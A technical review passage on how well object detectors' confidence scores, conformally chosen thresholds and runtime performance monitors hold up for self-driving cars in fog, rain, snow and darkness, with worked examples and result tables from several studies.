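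Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all apply a fixed mapping whose only input is the detector's score. Suppose that in clear weather 88% of bounding boxes with a score of 0.95 are correct, so the developer fits a correction that maps 0.95 to 0.88. If only 60% of such boxes are correct in rain, the correction still outputs 0.88, which is 28 percentage points too high.

Rain makes the correction inaccurate only if it changes the relation between score and precision, and it can greatly alter an image without doing so. For example, a blurred pedestrian might get an uncorrected score of 0.60 instead of 0.95. If boxes scored 0.60 are correct as often in rain as in clear weather, the correction remains accurate, even though the detector performs worse.

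Deshmukh and colleagues point out that a shift in conditions affects the candidate regions, the features computed from them and the behaviour of the final layers that produce the scores. Wet reflections might add false candidates with high scores, while fog might lower the scores of correct boxes. The first change requires reducing confidence more and the second requires raising it, so a single temperature can't suit both.

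Kuzucu and colleagues found that a correction fitted on one dataset can make calibration worse on another, even when weather isn't involved. They fitted isotonic regression on Objects365 and applied it to a detector running on COCO. Both datasets are collections of everyday photographs, but the error was 14.2%, compared with 12.8% without any correction and 1.3% when the same method was fitted on COCO.

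On street scenes, however, the same researchers found that most of the improvement remained in fog. They fitted their corrections on clear Cityscapes images and tested them on clear images, on images with common digital corruptions, and on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds artificial fog to the original images. The table gives the average mismatch between score and overlap.

| Method | Clear | Corrupted | Artificial fog |
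|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20.3% | 21.4% | 18.5% |
| Cal-DETR | 21.3% | 23.0% | 20.0% |
| Platt scaling | 9.6% | 17.7% | 11.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.0% | 16.4% | 10.0% |

Isotonic regression nearly halved the calibration error in fog but helped much less under the mixed corruptions. All three training losses in the comparison did worse in fog than no correction, contrary to what *Bridging Precision and Confidence* had reported for unfamiliar data.

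Isotonic regression improved calibration but did not restore the detector's performance in fog. A combined measure of false alarms, misses and badly placed boxes, on which lower is better, rose from 57.2 in clear weather to 69.4 in fog, and was 69.5 in fog after isotonic regression.

These 2024 results probably overstate how well post-hoc calibration works in real fog. Artificial fog leaves the camera, the streets and the objects unchanged, and it adds no drops on the lens or spray from other cars. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that the artificial fog is also uniform and limited to daytime. Real fog can be patchy and may come at night.

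### Lowering confidence for unfamiliar features

Density-aware calibration adds a second input to the correction, based on how closely the features behind a box resemble those of objects in the training data. Beemelmanns and colleagues developed a version for detectors in May 2026. The camera-based detector they used, PETR, starts with 900 object queries, each a list of 256 numbers, and refines them using images from six cameras. It then derives one candidate object's class, box and score from each refined query.

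After the detector is trained, the method collects the queries that matched real objects in the training images. For each class, it then trains a second model, a normalising flow, to estimate how densely these queries fill each region of the 256-dimensional space. A query for an ordinary car in daylight falls in a dense region. If snow or darkness changes the features, the query tends to move into a sparser region. The software converts the density into a familiarity value *d*, which is 0 for an average box in the calibration data and negative for a less familiar box.

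In density-aware temperature scaling, the temperature varies from box to box:

*T*(*d*) = *T* × [1 + *γ* tanh(*s* *d*)].

The fitted number *s* determines how strongly familiarity counts, and *γ* limits the change so that an extreme density can't produce an absurd score. For classification they set *γ* to 0.2, so the temperature can change by at most 20%. If the basic temperature is 1.5 and unfamiliar boxes get higher temperatures, a logit of 3.0 gives 0.92 for a very familiar box, 0.88 for an average one and 0.84 for a very unfamiliar one. (For a negative logit the effect is reversed, because a higher temperature moves every score towards 0.5.)

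The isotonic version first combines the score *p* and the familiarity *d* into one number,

*u* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*d* + *b*,

and then fits the usual step function to *u*. Take weights of 1 and 0.05, with *b* at zero, and two boxes that both score 0.80. The box with average familiarity keeps *u* = 0.80. The other has a familiarity of −3, so its *u* is 0.65, and the step function treats it like an ordinary box with a score of 0.65.

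The developer can fit all these parameters without images of bad weather. The method extrapolates from the link between familiarity and correctness in ordinary images, so it works in fog only if the same link holds there.

#### What the tests found

Beemelmanns and colleagues used nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded in several cities. They trained on its training images, fitted the corrections on 40% of the validation images and tested on the remaining 60%. To simulate bad conditions, they used MultiCorrupt, which applies artificial corruptions at three levels of severity to the nuScenes validation data. The camera results cover snow, fog, motion blur, excessive brightness and darkness, but not rain.

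A global correction uses one function for all ten classes, while a class-wise correction has a separate function for each. The table shows the camera detector's D-ECE, averaged over twelve operating thresholds.

| Correction | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Temperature scaling, global | 7.9% | 12.3% |
| Temperature scaling, class-wise | 5.3% | 10.3% |
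| Platt scaling, class-wise | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| Isotonic regression, global | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Isotonic regression, class-wise | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Isotonic regression with density, global | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| Isotonic regression with density, class-wise | 3.0% | 7.2% |

The paper describes ordinary post-hoc methods as close to the uncalibrated model under corruption. Its results support this only for the global versions, which reduce calibration error by only about one point. The class-wise versions do much better. Class-wise isotonic regression reduces the error under corruption from 13.0% to 7.4%, and adding density reduces it by only another 0.2 points. Even with the best corrections, corruption more than doubles the error.

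Fitting each class separately helps because the classes differ greatly in frequency. A global function is fitted mostly to the common ones, such as cars, and may be wrong for the rest. The error measure here also gives every class equal weight, which favours corrections fitted to each class. A measure that weighted all boxes equally might show a smaller advantage.

The small average gain from density conceals larger changes in both directions. For class-wise isotonic regression on the camera images, the results by type of corruption were:

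| Corruption | Without density | With density |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Fog | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Motion blur | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| Excessive brightness | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Darkness | 8.4% | 6.5% |

Density helped considerably in darkness but made the scores worse in fog. With the lidar detector, it raised the error of isotonic regression in snow from 7.4% to 9.0%. One plausible reason is that unfamiliar features don't always produce wrong boxes. If fog makes a car look unusual but the detector still finds it reliably, lowering the score creates error where there was little before. On the measure that also accounts for the accuracy of the box's position, density helped the camera detector in all five conditions, and the average fell from 24.3% to 22.2%.

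The method did better when the location changed than when the image quality changed. With training and calibration in Boston and testing in Singapore, the error was 10.1% without any correction, 5.1% with class-wise isotonic regression, and 3.6% with the density term added.

The same approach can correct the detector's estimate of position uncertainty by enlarging the standard deviation for unfamiliar objects. Under corruption, the miscalibration area for the object's centre was 0.051 without correction, 0.038 with a class-wise version of temperature scaling, and 0.035 when density was also used. As with the confidence scores, fitting each class separately accounted for most of the improvement.

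Estimating density takes extra time in each frame. The normalising flow needed about 9 milliseconds for 300 queries on a powerful data-centre processor. A simpler density model took 0.6 milliseconds, but its error under corruption was 7.43%, almost the same as the 7.45% for isotonic regression without density. On this evidence, a carmaker should first fit a separate correction for each class, and add density only if tests in the relevant weather show a benefit.

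### Tests on real fog, rain and snow

In November 2026, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, tested detectors on real bad weather. They trained five models only on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and tested them on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes with 490 images in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night. They applied no post-hoc correction. The calibration errors for four of the models were:

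| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| YOLO11m | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2% | 24.4% | 28.4% | 23.7% | 25.6% |
| DETR | 43.8% | 53.1% | 54.8% | 53.9% | 57.9% |

Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO models' confidence remains reliable across weather conditions. That would be remarkable, since YOLO11m's mean average precision fell by 54% at night and its recall for people dropped from 55% to 36%. The conclusion is doubtful because they use the standard binned calibration error, with a required overlap of 0.5, but don't state the number of bins or the minimum score for including a box.

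If the lowest score was close to zero, the dilution by worthless boxes described earlier could account for most of the result. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* ran another YOLO model on BDD100K with a minimum score of 0.001 and got 3.34 million boxes from 21,831 images, or about 153 per image. Suppose 130 of 150 boxes in an image score around 0.01, and about 1% of them are correct. Their gap is zero. If the other 20 boxes have scores that are 15 points too high, the overall error is

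(20/150) × 15 = 2 points.

The calibration error can therefore be as low as 2% even if confidence and accuracy differ widely for the boxes that a car would use. The same effect could explain why YOLO11m's error fell at night. If darkness leaves fewer boxes with high scores, those with scores near zero count for more in the average. Settling the question would require repeating the calculation with only the boxes above an operating threshold.

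The comparison between detectors is also uncertain, because the models may have kept different shares of low-scoring boxes. DETR was a weak detector in this experiment, with a mean average precision of 0.28 in clear weather against 0.56 to 0.68 for the others, so its very high error may reflect poor training more than its design.

The change in Faster R-CNN between clear weather and rain is more informative. Its calibration error was 20.2% in clear weather, and a post-hoc correction could probably have removed most of that. In rain the error was 8.2 points higher. If the scores were too high in both conditions, a correction fitted in clear weather might leave a gap of roughly that size in rain. This estimate is rough because the two datasets also differ in cameras and locations.

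*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, from the same month, uses real images to test a correction that draws on more than the detector's score. It estimates the probability that each box is real from 68 inputs, including the score, the box's size and position, how crowded the surroundings are, the probabilities of other classes, and a summary of the detector's internal features. Two boxes with the same score can therefore get different probabilities. The developers fitted the model, a set of decision trees, on BDD100K training images and left the detector unchanged.

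The model had a very low average error on new BDD100K images, including rain and night scenes. But that figure covers every box down to a score of 0.001, so it too is low partly because of the many near-worthless boxes. The developers also ran a more demanding test, checking the probabilities near the cut-offs that a car might use. This showed that the model underestimated probabilities in real fog, as described earlier.

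The underestimates appeared at a cut-off of 9.1%, which suits a user who would accept ten false alarms to avoid one missed object, since 1/(1 + 10) = 0.091. Because the probabilities in fog are too low, the system would probably discard some boxes whose true chance of being real is above the cut-off, and so miss more objects than that user would accept. Lowering the confidence of unfamiliar boxes could make this error worse, so a developer needs to know whether the scores are too high or too low before applying such a correction.

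A separate correction for each kind of weather could raise confidence scores in fog and lower them in rain, if the data required it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a plan to test this. One obstacle is that its real bad-weather dataset has only 187 usable images of rain and 256 of fog, which a class-wise correction would have to divide further. The car must also recognise the weather to choose the right correction, and the paper's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions.

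## Objects that are missed and so get no confidence score

Suppose one set of street images shows 100 pedestrians in clear weather and another shows 100 in fog. A detector gives a score of 0.9 to every box it outputs.

| Weather | Pedestrians | Boxes | Correct boxes | Precision | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 | 90 | 81 | 90% | 19 |
| Fog | 100 | 40 | 36 | 90% | 64 |

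The scores are calibrated in both conditions, because 90% of the boxes scored 0.9 are correct, but the detector misses 19 pedestrians in clear weather and 64 in fog. Correcting the scores would not help, since they are already calibrated. The planning software can't detect the misses from the scores either, because a street with fewer people on it would produce the same 40 confident boxes.

Real detectors can fail in much the same way. Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one driving dataset and tested it on another. At its operating threshold, 13% of its boxes were wrong but it missed 58% of the objects, according to the review in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*.

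A lower confidence threshold would recover the missed pedestrians whose boxes scored too low, but not those for whom the detector produced no box. A separate monitor may be able to estimate misses during driving, and a developer can limit them beforehand by using labelled images to choose the threshold.

### Choosing a threshold that limits misses

Conformal risk control, which dates from 2022, sets a threshold so that the expected error rate stays within a chosen limit. To limit misses, the developer defines the loss for image *i* at threshold *τ* as the share of its objects that the detector misses:

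*L*<sub>*i*</sub>(*τ*) = (objects in image *i* without a matching box scored at least *τ*) / (all objects in image *i*).

If the detector finds four of five pedestrians, the loss is 0.2. The developer computes this loss for *n* labelled calibration images that the detector did not see in training, and takes the average, *R̂*(*τ*). For a limit *α*, the operating threshold is

*τ̂* = max { *τ* : [*n* / (*n* + 1)] *R̂*(*τ*) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α* }.

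The formula picks the highest threshold that qualifies because a higher threshold lets through fewer false alarms. The term 1/(*n* + 1) allows for the next image, as if the detector were going to miss everything in it. With 99 calibration images and a limit of 20%, the condition is

0.99 *R̂*(*τ*) + 0.01 ≤ 0.20,

so the average miss rate on the calibration images can be at most 0.19/0.99, or 19.2%. Suppose the developer tries four thresholds:

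| Threshold | Average miss rate in calibration | Left-hand side of the condition | Within the 20% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24.0% | 24.8% | No |
| 0.40 | 19.5% | 20.3% | No |
| 0.35 | 18.8% | 19.6% | Yes |
| 0.30 | 17.0% | 17.8% | Yes |

The developer chooses 0.35. A threshold of 0.40 has an average below 20%, but it doesn't qualify because the margin is too small for only 99 images. The highest average that would qualify is 19.9% with 999 images and 11.1% with nine. With three images or fewer, no threshold would qualify.

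The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. If the developer already knew the losses for the new image, they could choose the highest threshold at which the average loss over all *n* + 1 images was at most *α*. Since the new image is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, its expected miss rate at that threshold is also at most *α*. The real formula uses the worst possible loss for the new image, so it gives the same threshold or a lower one. A lower threshold only adds boxes, so it can't raise the miss rate.

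The scores don't have to be calibrated for this to work. If they poorly separate real objects from false ones, the limit still holds, but the car gets more false alarms.

The formula is also not much stricter than it needs to be. For losses that vary continuously, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) show in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* that the expected loss is at least *α* − 2/(*n* + 1), which would be 18% in the example. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to use some of the remaining allowed loss.

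The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new images, so the detector can still miss everyone in a particular image. The average also gives each image the same weight, so missing the only pedestrian in an image counts as a loss of 100%, while missing one person in a crowd of 20 counts as 5%.

Andéol and colleagues give images with no objects a loss of zero, so if half the images are empty, a 20% limit on the average loss allows an average miss rate of 40% in the rest. An experiment in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) leaves out empty images, but it also ignores objects that cover less than 0.1% of the image. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that would exclude a pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 65 high, who may be just far enough away for a car to stop in time.

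### Why persistent weather breaks the guarantee

Images are exchangeable if they are independent random draws from the same source. The images from one drive are not exchangeable, because if it is foggy now, it will almost certainly be foggy in the next frame, and probably in ten minutes.

Suppose 90% of the calibration images show clear weather and 10% show fog, and that at the chosen threshold the detector misses 18% of objects in clear weather and 38% in fog, for an average of 20%. Over a year with the same mix of weather, the car would miss about 20% of objects, but on a foggy morning it would miss 38% until the fog cleared.

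Persistence also makes a dataset smaller than it looks. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied lidar detectors on nuScenes, where consecutive labelled frames are half a second apart and show nearly the same scene. They argue that the independent unit is therefore the whole recording, about 20 seconds long. To show with error probability *δ* that an error rate is within *α*, a tester needs at least

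*n* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*)

independent units, even if no error occurs in any of them. For a 10% limit and an error probability of 5%, that is 29 recordings, and for a 1% limit it is 299. After Patel and Jung had divided their data, each part had only 9 to 12 recordings in rain. Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise, about the average alone, and can work with fewer units, but hundreds of frames from ten rainy drives still tell a developer about only ten drives.

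They also applied thresholds chosen in clear weather to recordings made in rain. These thresholds limited the share of accepted detections that were wrong, which does not count missed objects. With one threshold, chosen to keep this share within 10%, the share rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. Treating frames as independent, they found that the limit no longer held, but when they treated only whole recordings as independent, they had too few data to tell.

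A developer can try to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the present conditions. If 10% of the calibration images show fog and today's entire drive is in fog, each fog image gets a weight of 10 and each clear one a weight of zero, which is the same as calibrating on the fog images alone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that large weights can require more calibration images, and that a full guarantee must also account for errors in estimating the weights. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) notes that most guarantees for changing data hold only in the long run or in a relaxed form.

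### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

If the weather is known, the simplest solution is a separate threshold for each condition. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal tested this in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. They used YOLOv8x, a detector trained on everyday photographs, without retraining it. They set the miss limit at 20%, repeatedly split the images at random into calibration and test halves, and kept near-duplicate images in the same half.

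The first dataset, DAWN, contains real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. A single threshold for all four conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and the miss rate there exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits. With a separate threshold for each condition, the miss rate was between 18.8% and 19.4% in all four, and there were 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

Night images from BDD100K were much harder. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate back within 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for. The tracker might remove boxes that appear only briefly, but it might also remove some of the faint pedestrians that the low threshold was meant to keep.

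Part of the reason is probably that some objects have no box at all. Taylor and colleagues kept every box with a score of at least 0.001, and 11% to 18% of objects still had no matching box. If 18 objects in 100 have none, a detector that may miss at most 20% of objects has to keep the boxes of at least 80 of the other 82. To do that, it may have to lower its threshold to scores at which almost every box is false. No threshold could meet a 10% limit, which would require a better detector or another sensor.

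The results also depend on the datasets' weather labels, and the study's camera-based estimators could not isolate fog. When fog can't be confirmed or ruled out, a car could use the lowest threshold among the conditions that seem possible, though this would cause more false alarms. Even with a correct label, the guarantee assumes that images within each condition are exchangeable, which may not hold for fog because the label covers both thin mist and dense fog.

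### Putting a price on a missed object

A limit on misses leaves the developer with however many false alarms result. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose a rule in which the developer first chooses *λ*, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The total cost is then

*λ* × (missed objects) + (false alarms).

Take a box that has probability *p* of showing a real object. If the software keeps it, the box is a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*. If the software discards it, a real object is lost with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *λp*. Keeping the box is at least as cheap when

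1 − *p* ≤ *λp*.

Adding *p* to both sides gives 1 ≤ (1 + *λ*)*p*, so the software should keep the box if

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + *λ*).

This is the earlier formula for the operating threshold, where *λ* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad (*λ* = 1), the software keeps boxes that are at least 50% likely to be real. At *λ* = 100, the cut-off is about 1%.

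Stating *λ* explicitly can reveal a poor choice of threshold. Developers often choose the threshold that maximises F<sub>1</sub>, a summary score that weights precision and recall equally. With the probabilities in this study, that is equivalent to a *λ* of about 1.8, which treats a miss as 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would accept that ratio for a missed pedestrian.

The rule requires calibrated probabilities, and the ones in this study were too low in fog. The rule also has no effect on a pedestrian without a box, who adds *λ* to the loss whatever the software decides. The system can calculate its expected number of false alarms without labels by adding up 1 − *p* over the boxes it keeps. It could likewise estimate how many objects it missed by adding up *p* over the boxes it discards, but that sum would leave out every object that never had a box.

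#### Results so far and remaining plans

When Taylor and colleagues tested the rule, using a separate threshold for each kind of weather instead of a common one barely changed the combined penalty for misses and false alarms at a given *λ*. The penalty was between 0.98 and 1.03 times its previous value. This is compatible with the large benefit of separate thresholds under a miss limit. In bad weather, meeting a fixed miss limit means lowering the threshold until the detector finds enough objects, however many false alarms that adds. With a fixed *λ*, the threshold stops falling once extra boxes would add more to the penalty through false alarms than they remove by preventing misses, so the miss rate can rise.

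They also tried to choose a threshold for each image from its pixels, the pattern of its scores or the detector's features. All these attempts failed tests whose criteria they had set in advance. Choosing the best threshold for each image in hindsight looked much better, but 87% to 91% of that advantage was due to chance. This is evidence against adjusting the threshold to the quality of each image, as *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* proposes, at least for this detector. Adding the detector's internal outputs to the probability model lowered the cost, but by only 2.8% on BDD100K.

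Taylor and colleagues have not yet done the part that matters most for safety, which is to apply conformal risk control to *λ* itself. For each weather condition, they plan to find the smallest *λ* that keeps misses within the limit, and the car would use that value or the developer's own, whichever is larger. The method should work even if the probabilities are wrong, because raising *λ* only ever adds boxes. But they have not shown how many false alarms this would cause at night, and the earlier thresholds suggest there could be a great many. They also have yet to fully compare costs against fixed thresholds and to correct the probabilities separately for each condition.

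### Which guarantees count missed objects

A conformal guarantee for a detector may not cover missed objects. SeqCRC, a method by Andéol and colleagues, sets a confidence threshold, then a margin to add around each box and a set of possible classes for each object. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, calculate intervals for box corners and sets of classes on three driving datasets. Outside driving, *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) sets a threshold for finding possible tumours in lung scans, and *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) sets one for camera-based fire alarms.

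| Work | Error that the guarantee limits | Do missed objects count? |
|---|---|---|
| *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, thresholds by weather | Share of objects in an image without a matching box | Yes |
| *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* | Share of nodules in a scan that the detector misses | Yes |
| Andéol and colleagues, threshold | Fewer boxes than objects | Only in number |
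| Andéol and colleagues, margins | Share of objects that their matched, enlarged boxes fail to cover | Yes, but a box meant for something else may cover them |
| Ries and colleagues | Wrong position or class | No |
| *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* | Image with fire or smoke but no alarm | Only if the whole image raises no alarm |
| Patel and Jung | Share of accepted detections that are wrong | No |

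The two main losses that SeqCRC offers for its threshold only count boxes, so if an image shows five pedestrians and the detector draws five boxes around lamp posts, the loss is zero. The margins provide a stricter check, because the method matches each real object to its nearest box and enlarges all the boxes until they cover enough of the objects. But if the detector misses a pedestrian standing in front of a van, the enlarged box around the van may cover the pedestrian. The guarantee would then hold even though the planner had no separate record of a person.

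The enlarged boxes can also become too large to be useful. On COCO, with a total error limit of 10%, one way of matching objects to boxes made the boxes 29 times as wide and high on average, while another enlarged them by only about 6%. Taylor and colleagues repeated four of the YOLOv8x experiments and needed smaller margins than published in all four. They concluded that the difference most likely came from a fault in the official code, which misplaces boxes when it processes several images at once. Their own threshold test measures misses better than counting boxes does, because it requires a matching box for each object.

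Intervals for a box's position can't limit misses, because they rely on the distance between the predicted corner and the true one, and a missed object has no predicted corner. The intervals of Ries and colleagues can still help a planner pass a detected cyclist at a safe distance.

The lung-scan study is the closest to what a car needs, and its trade-off between misses and false alarms varies as widely as the trade-off for the night images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that limiting misses to 10% led to 2.25 false alarms per scan for nodules that at least three doctors had marked, but 118 per scan on the set where the doctors agreed least.

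Limiting misses and false alarms together is harder, because precision can go up or down when a developer lowers the threshold, depending on whether the next box is correct. According to *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), the standard formula can fail arbitrarily badly for a loss that can move in either direction like this. The paper offers guarantees for procedures whose results meet a stability condition. Andéol and colleagues tried replacing precision with an upper bound on the error that moves in only one direction as the threshold drops, but the bound was generally too loose to use.

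Limiting wrong detections can also cause misses. Patel and Jung carried thresholds over to new conditions. The thresholds that could be shown to keep wrong detections within 1%, assuming independent frames, accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so the planner would have lost the rest of the cars that the detector had correctly found.

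## Monitors that estimate a detector's performance while it drives

A threshold chosen in advance limits misses only in conditions that resemble the calibration images. When a car enters a fog bank, its detector works less well, but the car has no labelled images for counting the errors. A performance monitor uses what the car can observe while driving to estimate how well the detector is working. It can output an alarm, a predicted accuracy or a predicted miss rate, and the car's software can respond by slowing down or warning the driver.

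Monitors differ mainly in the information they use.

| Information used | Training target | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera image alone | Image quality, or how badly perception did on similar images | A quality or failure score | Alarms for poor images that the detector handles well |
| The detector's internal features | Accuracy or misses on labelled images | Predicted accuracy, or the probability of a miss | Worse predictions in new places and weather |
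| The detector's boxes over several frames | Usually none, because engineers write the rules | A list of broken rules | No alarm for objects that the detector never finds |
| Lidar, radar, a second camera or a map | None, or recorded examples of faults | A disagreement, sometimes with the likely faulty component | No alarm when all sensors miss the same object |

### Judging the image alone

Dirt on the lens is the simplest case. While the car moves, the scenery shifts across the image but a patch of mud stays in place, so software can look for regions that remain blurred or dark over many frames. A plain sky or an unlit road can be mistaken for dirt, and the check works less well for a clear drop of water because the background still moves behind it. For fog, software can estimate visibility from how fast contrast fades with distance.

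Such checks measure the state of the image, which only indirectly indicates whether perception fails. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues trained a model to predict the failure itself in *Introspective Perception* (2016). Their drone flew through dense forest, estimated distances with a single forward camera and chose among 78 possible paths. The model learned to predict the share of these paths that the drone's software correctly classified as clear or blocked. A pair of stereo cameras on the same flights supplied the correct answers, so nobody had to label the 60,000 images by hand.

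The model took the current image and the optical flow (how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame) and produced a failure score between 0 and 1. When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone interrupted its plan and moved without turning for about three seconds to get better images. With this monitor, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average without crashing, and the benefit was larger where the trees were closer together. The monitor raised alarms for overexposed images, fast rotations and open ground, which its training data did not include. It also predicted errors better than the perception software's own uncertainty did.

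*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (February 2026) measures image quality with the detector's own features. It adds a small network that arranges images by how degraded they are, whatever they show, and then measures each image's distance from a reference for clean images. This distance separated clean from degraded images well, including in natural bad weather, and did better than the detector's uncertainty and standard measures of image quality. This is among the stronger recent results on real weather, but a large distance shows only that the image is degraded, and the paper leaves a closer link to the reliability of the detections for future work.

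### Unfamiliar images and objects

Oksuz and colleagues proposed a "self-aware" detector that can reject a whole image, so that a person can deal with the scene. Their basic version needs no extra network. The software takes the three highest confidence scores in the image and calculates

*u* = [(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) + (1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)] / 3.

An image with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 has an uncertainty of 0.10, and one with scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 has an uncertainty of 0.70. If the limit is 0.50, the detector accepts the first image and rejects the second. To choose the limit without a set of unfamiliar images, the researchers blacked out every labelled object in ordinary images and treated the results as images to reject.

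They tested the driving version on 45,000 street images and on 110,000 images, such as pictures of wildlife and house numbers, that contained none of the objects from training. The uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 97% to 98%. AUROC here is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. Averaging the uncertainty over all boxes gave only 84% and 92% for the two detectors, probably because most boxes in an image are low-scoring noise.

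The full test also contains street images with artificial fog, blur and other corruptions. A detector loses points for rejecting a mildly or moderately corrupted image, so it cannot score well by rejecting everything. It may reject the most heavily corrupted images without penalty. It also loses points for accepting an image without familiar objects.

Average precision fell as the uncertainty score rose, so the score gives some indication of performance. But it mostly reflects whether the image contains a few easy objects. Three clearly visible vans produce a low score even if the detector misses a pedestrian between them, and an empty motorway could produce a high one.

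Other methods detect unfamiliar objects instead of unfamiliar images. In *SAFE*, Wilson et al. (2023) trained a small network to distinguish ordinary detections from detections in images altered to disturb the detector. On the OpenImages collection, this cut the false positive rate from 48.3% to 17.7% at a true positive rate of 95%. Like density-aware calibration, the method assesses only detected objects, so it can't assess an object if the detector outputs no box for it.

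Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger, since some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones lead to errors. A detector trained on summer images may easily find a pedestrian in a winter coat, then miss someone half hidden on an ordinary street. They therefore recommend judging monitors by whether they catch wrong outputs.

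### Predicting accuracy from the detector's internal features

A detector turns each image into many layers of numbers, called features, before it outputs any boxes. These features can contain traces of an object the detector missed, or signs of blur and clutter that usually accompany errors. A developer can run the detector on labelled images, measure how well it did, and train a second network to predict its performance from the features alone.

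Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, did this for single frames. They calculated mean average precision for each frame and labelled the worst frames as failures. They then trained a classifier to predict this label from the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the last layer of the detector's feature extractor. The table gives the classifier's AUROC for a smaller and a larger version of the detector.

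| Training data | Test data | Smaller detector | Larger detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 0.70 | 0.59 |

KITTI consists of daytime street scenes in mostly dry weather, while BDD100K includes rain and night. The third row is therefore an early test on conditions absent from training, and the monitor did well. This test may have been fairly easy, because a detector trained only on KITTI probably fails in obvious ways at night. In the opposite direction, the result for the larger detector was close to chance. Across all the tests, the monitor flagged between 52% and 82% of the bad frames.

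The results also show why monitors should be compared with very simple rules. The researchers tested a rule that treats a large number of confident boxes as a sign of failure, and its AUROC on KITTI with the larger detector was 0.11. Reversing the rule, so that few confident boxes count as a bad sign, would give 0.89, better than the trained monitor's 0.85. On BDD100K the reversed rule would reach only 0.64, clearly worse than the monitor.

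Accuracy measured on single frames fluctuates because a tiny change of viewpoint can add or remove a detection. In a second paper, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub therefore predicted mean average precision over a sliding window of ten frames. The monitor combines features from several layers and places the predicted precision in one of five ranges, from 0–0.2 to 0.8–1. They trained the detector on one dataset and the monitor on another, with artificial fog, snow and rain added to some images, and tested both on a third.

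The monitor misclassified 18% to 35% of windows, but it was better at the simpler task of recognising values below 0.4. With false alarms in 5% of the acceptable windows, it detected 88% to 95% of the bad ones, while two simpler monitors detected between 8% and 71%. It took 3.3 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 28 for the detector.

These figures need some caution because two of them contradict each other. In one test the monitor caught 95.3% of bad windows at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the paper also gives 10.9% as the false-alarm rate needed to catch 95%.

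#### Monitors that predict missed objects

Mean average precision can hide a single missed person, because it averages over classes and objects. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) trains a monitor to predict whether the detector has missed at least one object in a frame. The monitor takes features from four layers of the detector and learns how much weight to give each. On KITTI, its AUROC was 0.91 with DETR and 0.84 with Faster R-CNN. On the more varied BDD100K, it was 0.80 and 0.72.

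With Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, the monitor overlooked only 3% of the frames with a miss. That figure isn't enough to judge the monitor, because one that raised an alarm for every frame would overlook none, and the AUROC of 0.72 suggests that many of its alarms were false. The training and test images came from the same dataset, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would work in new weather.

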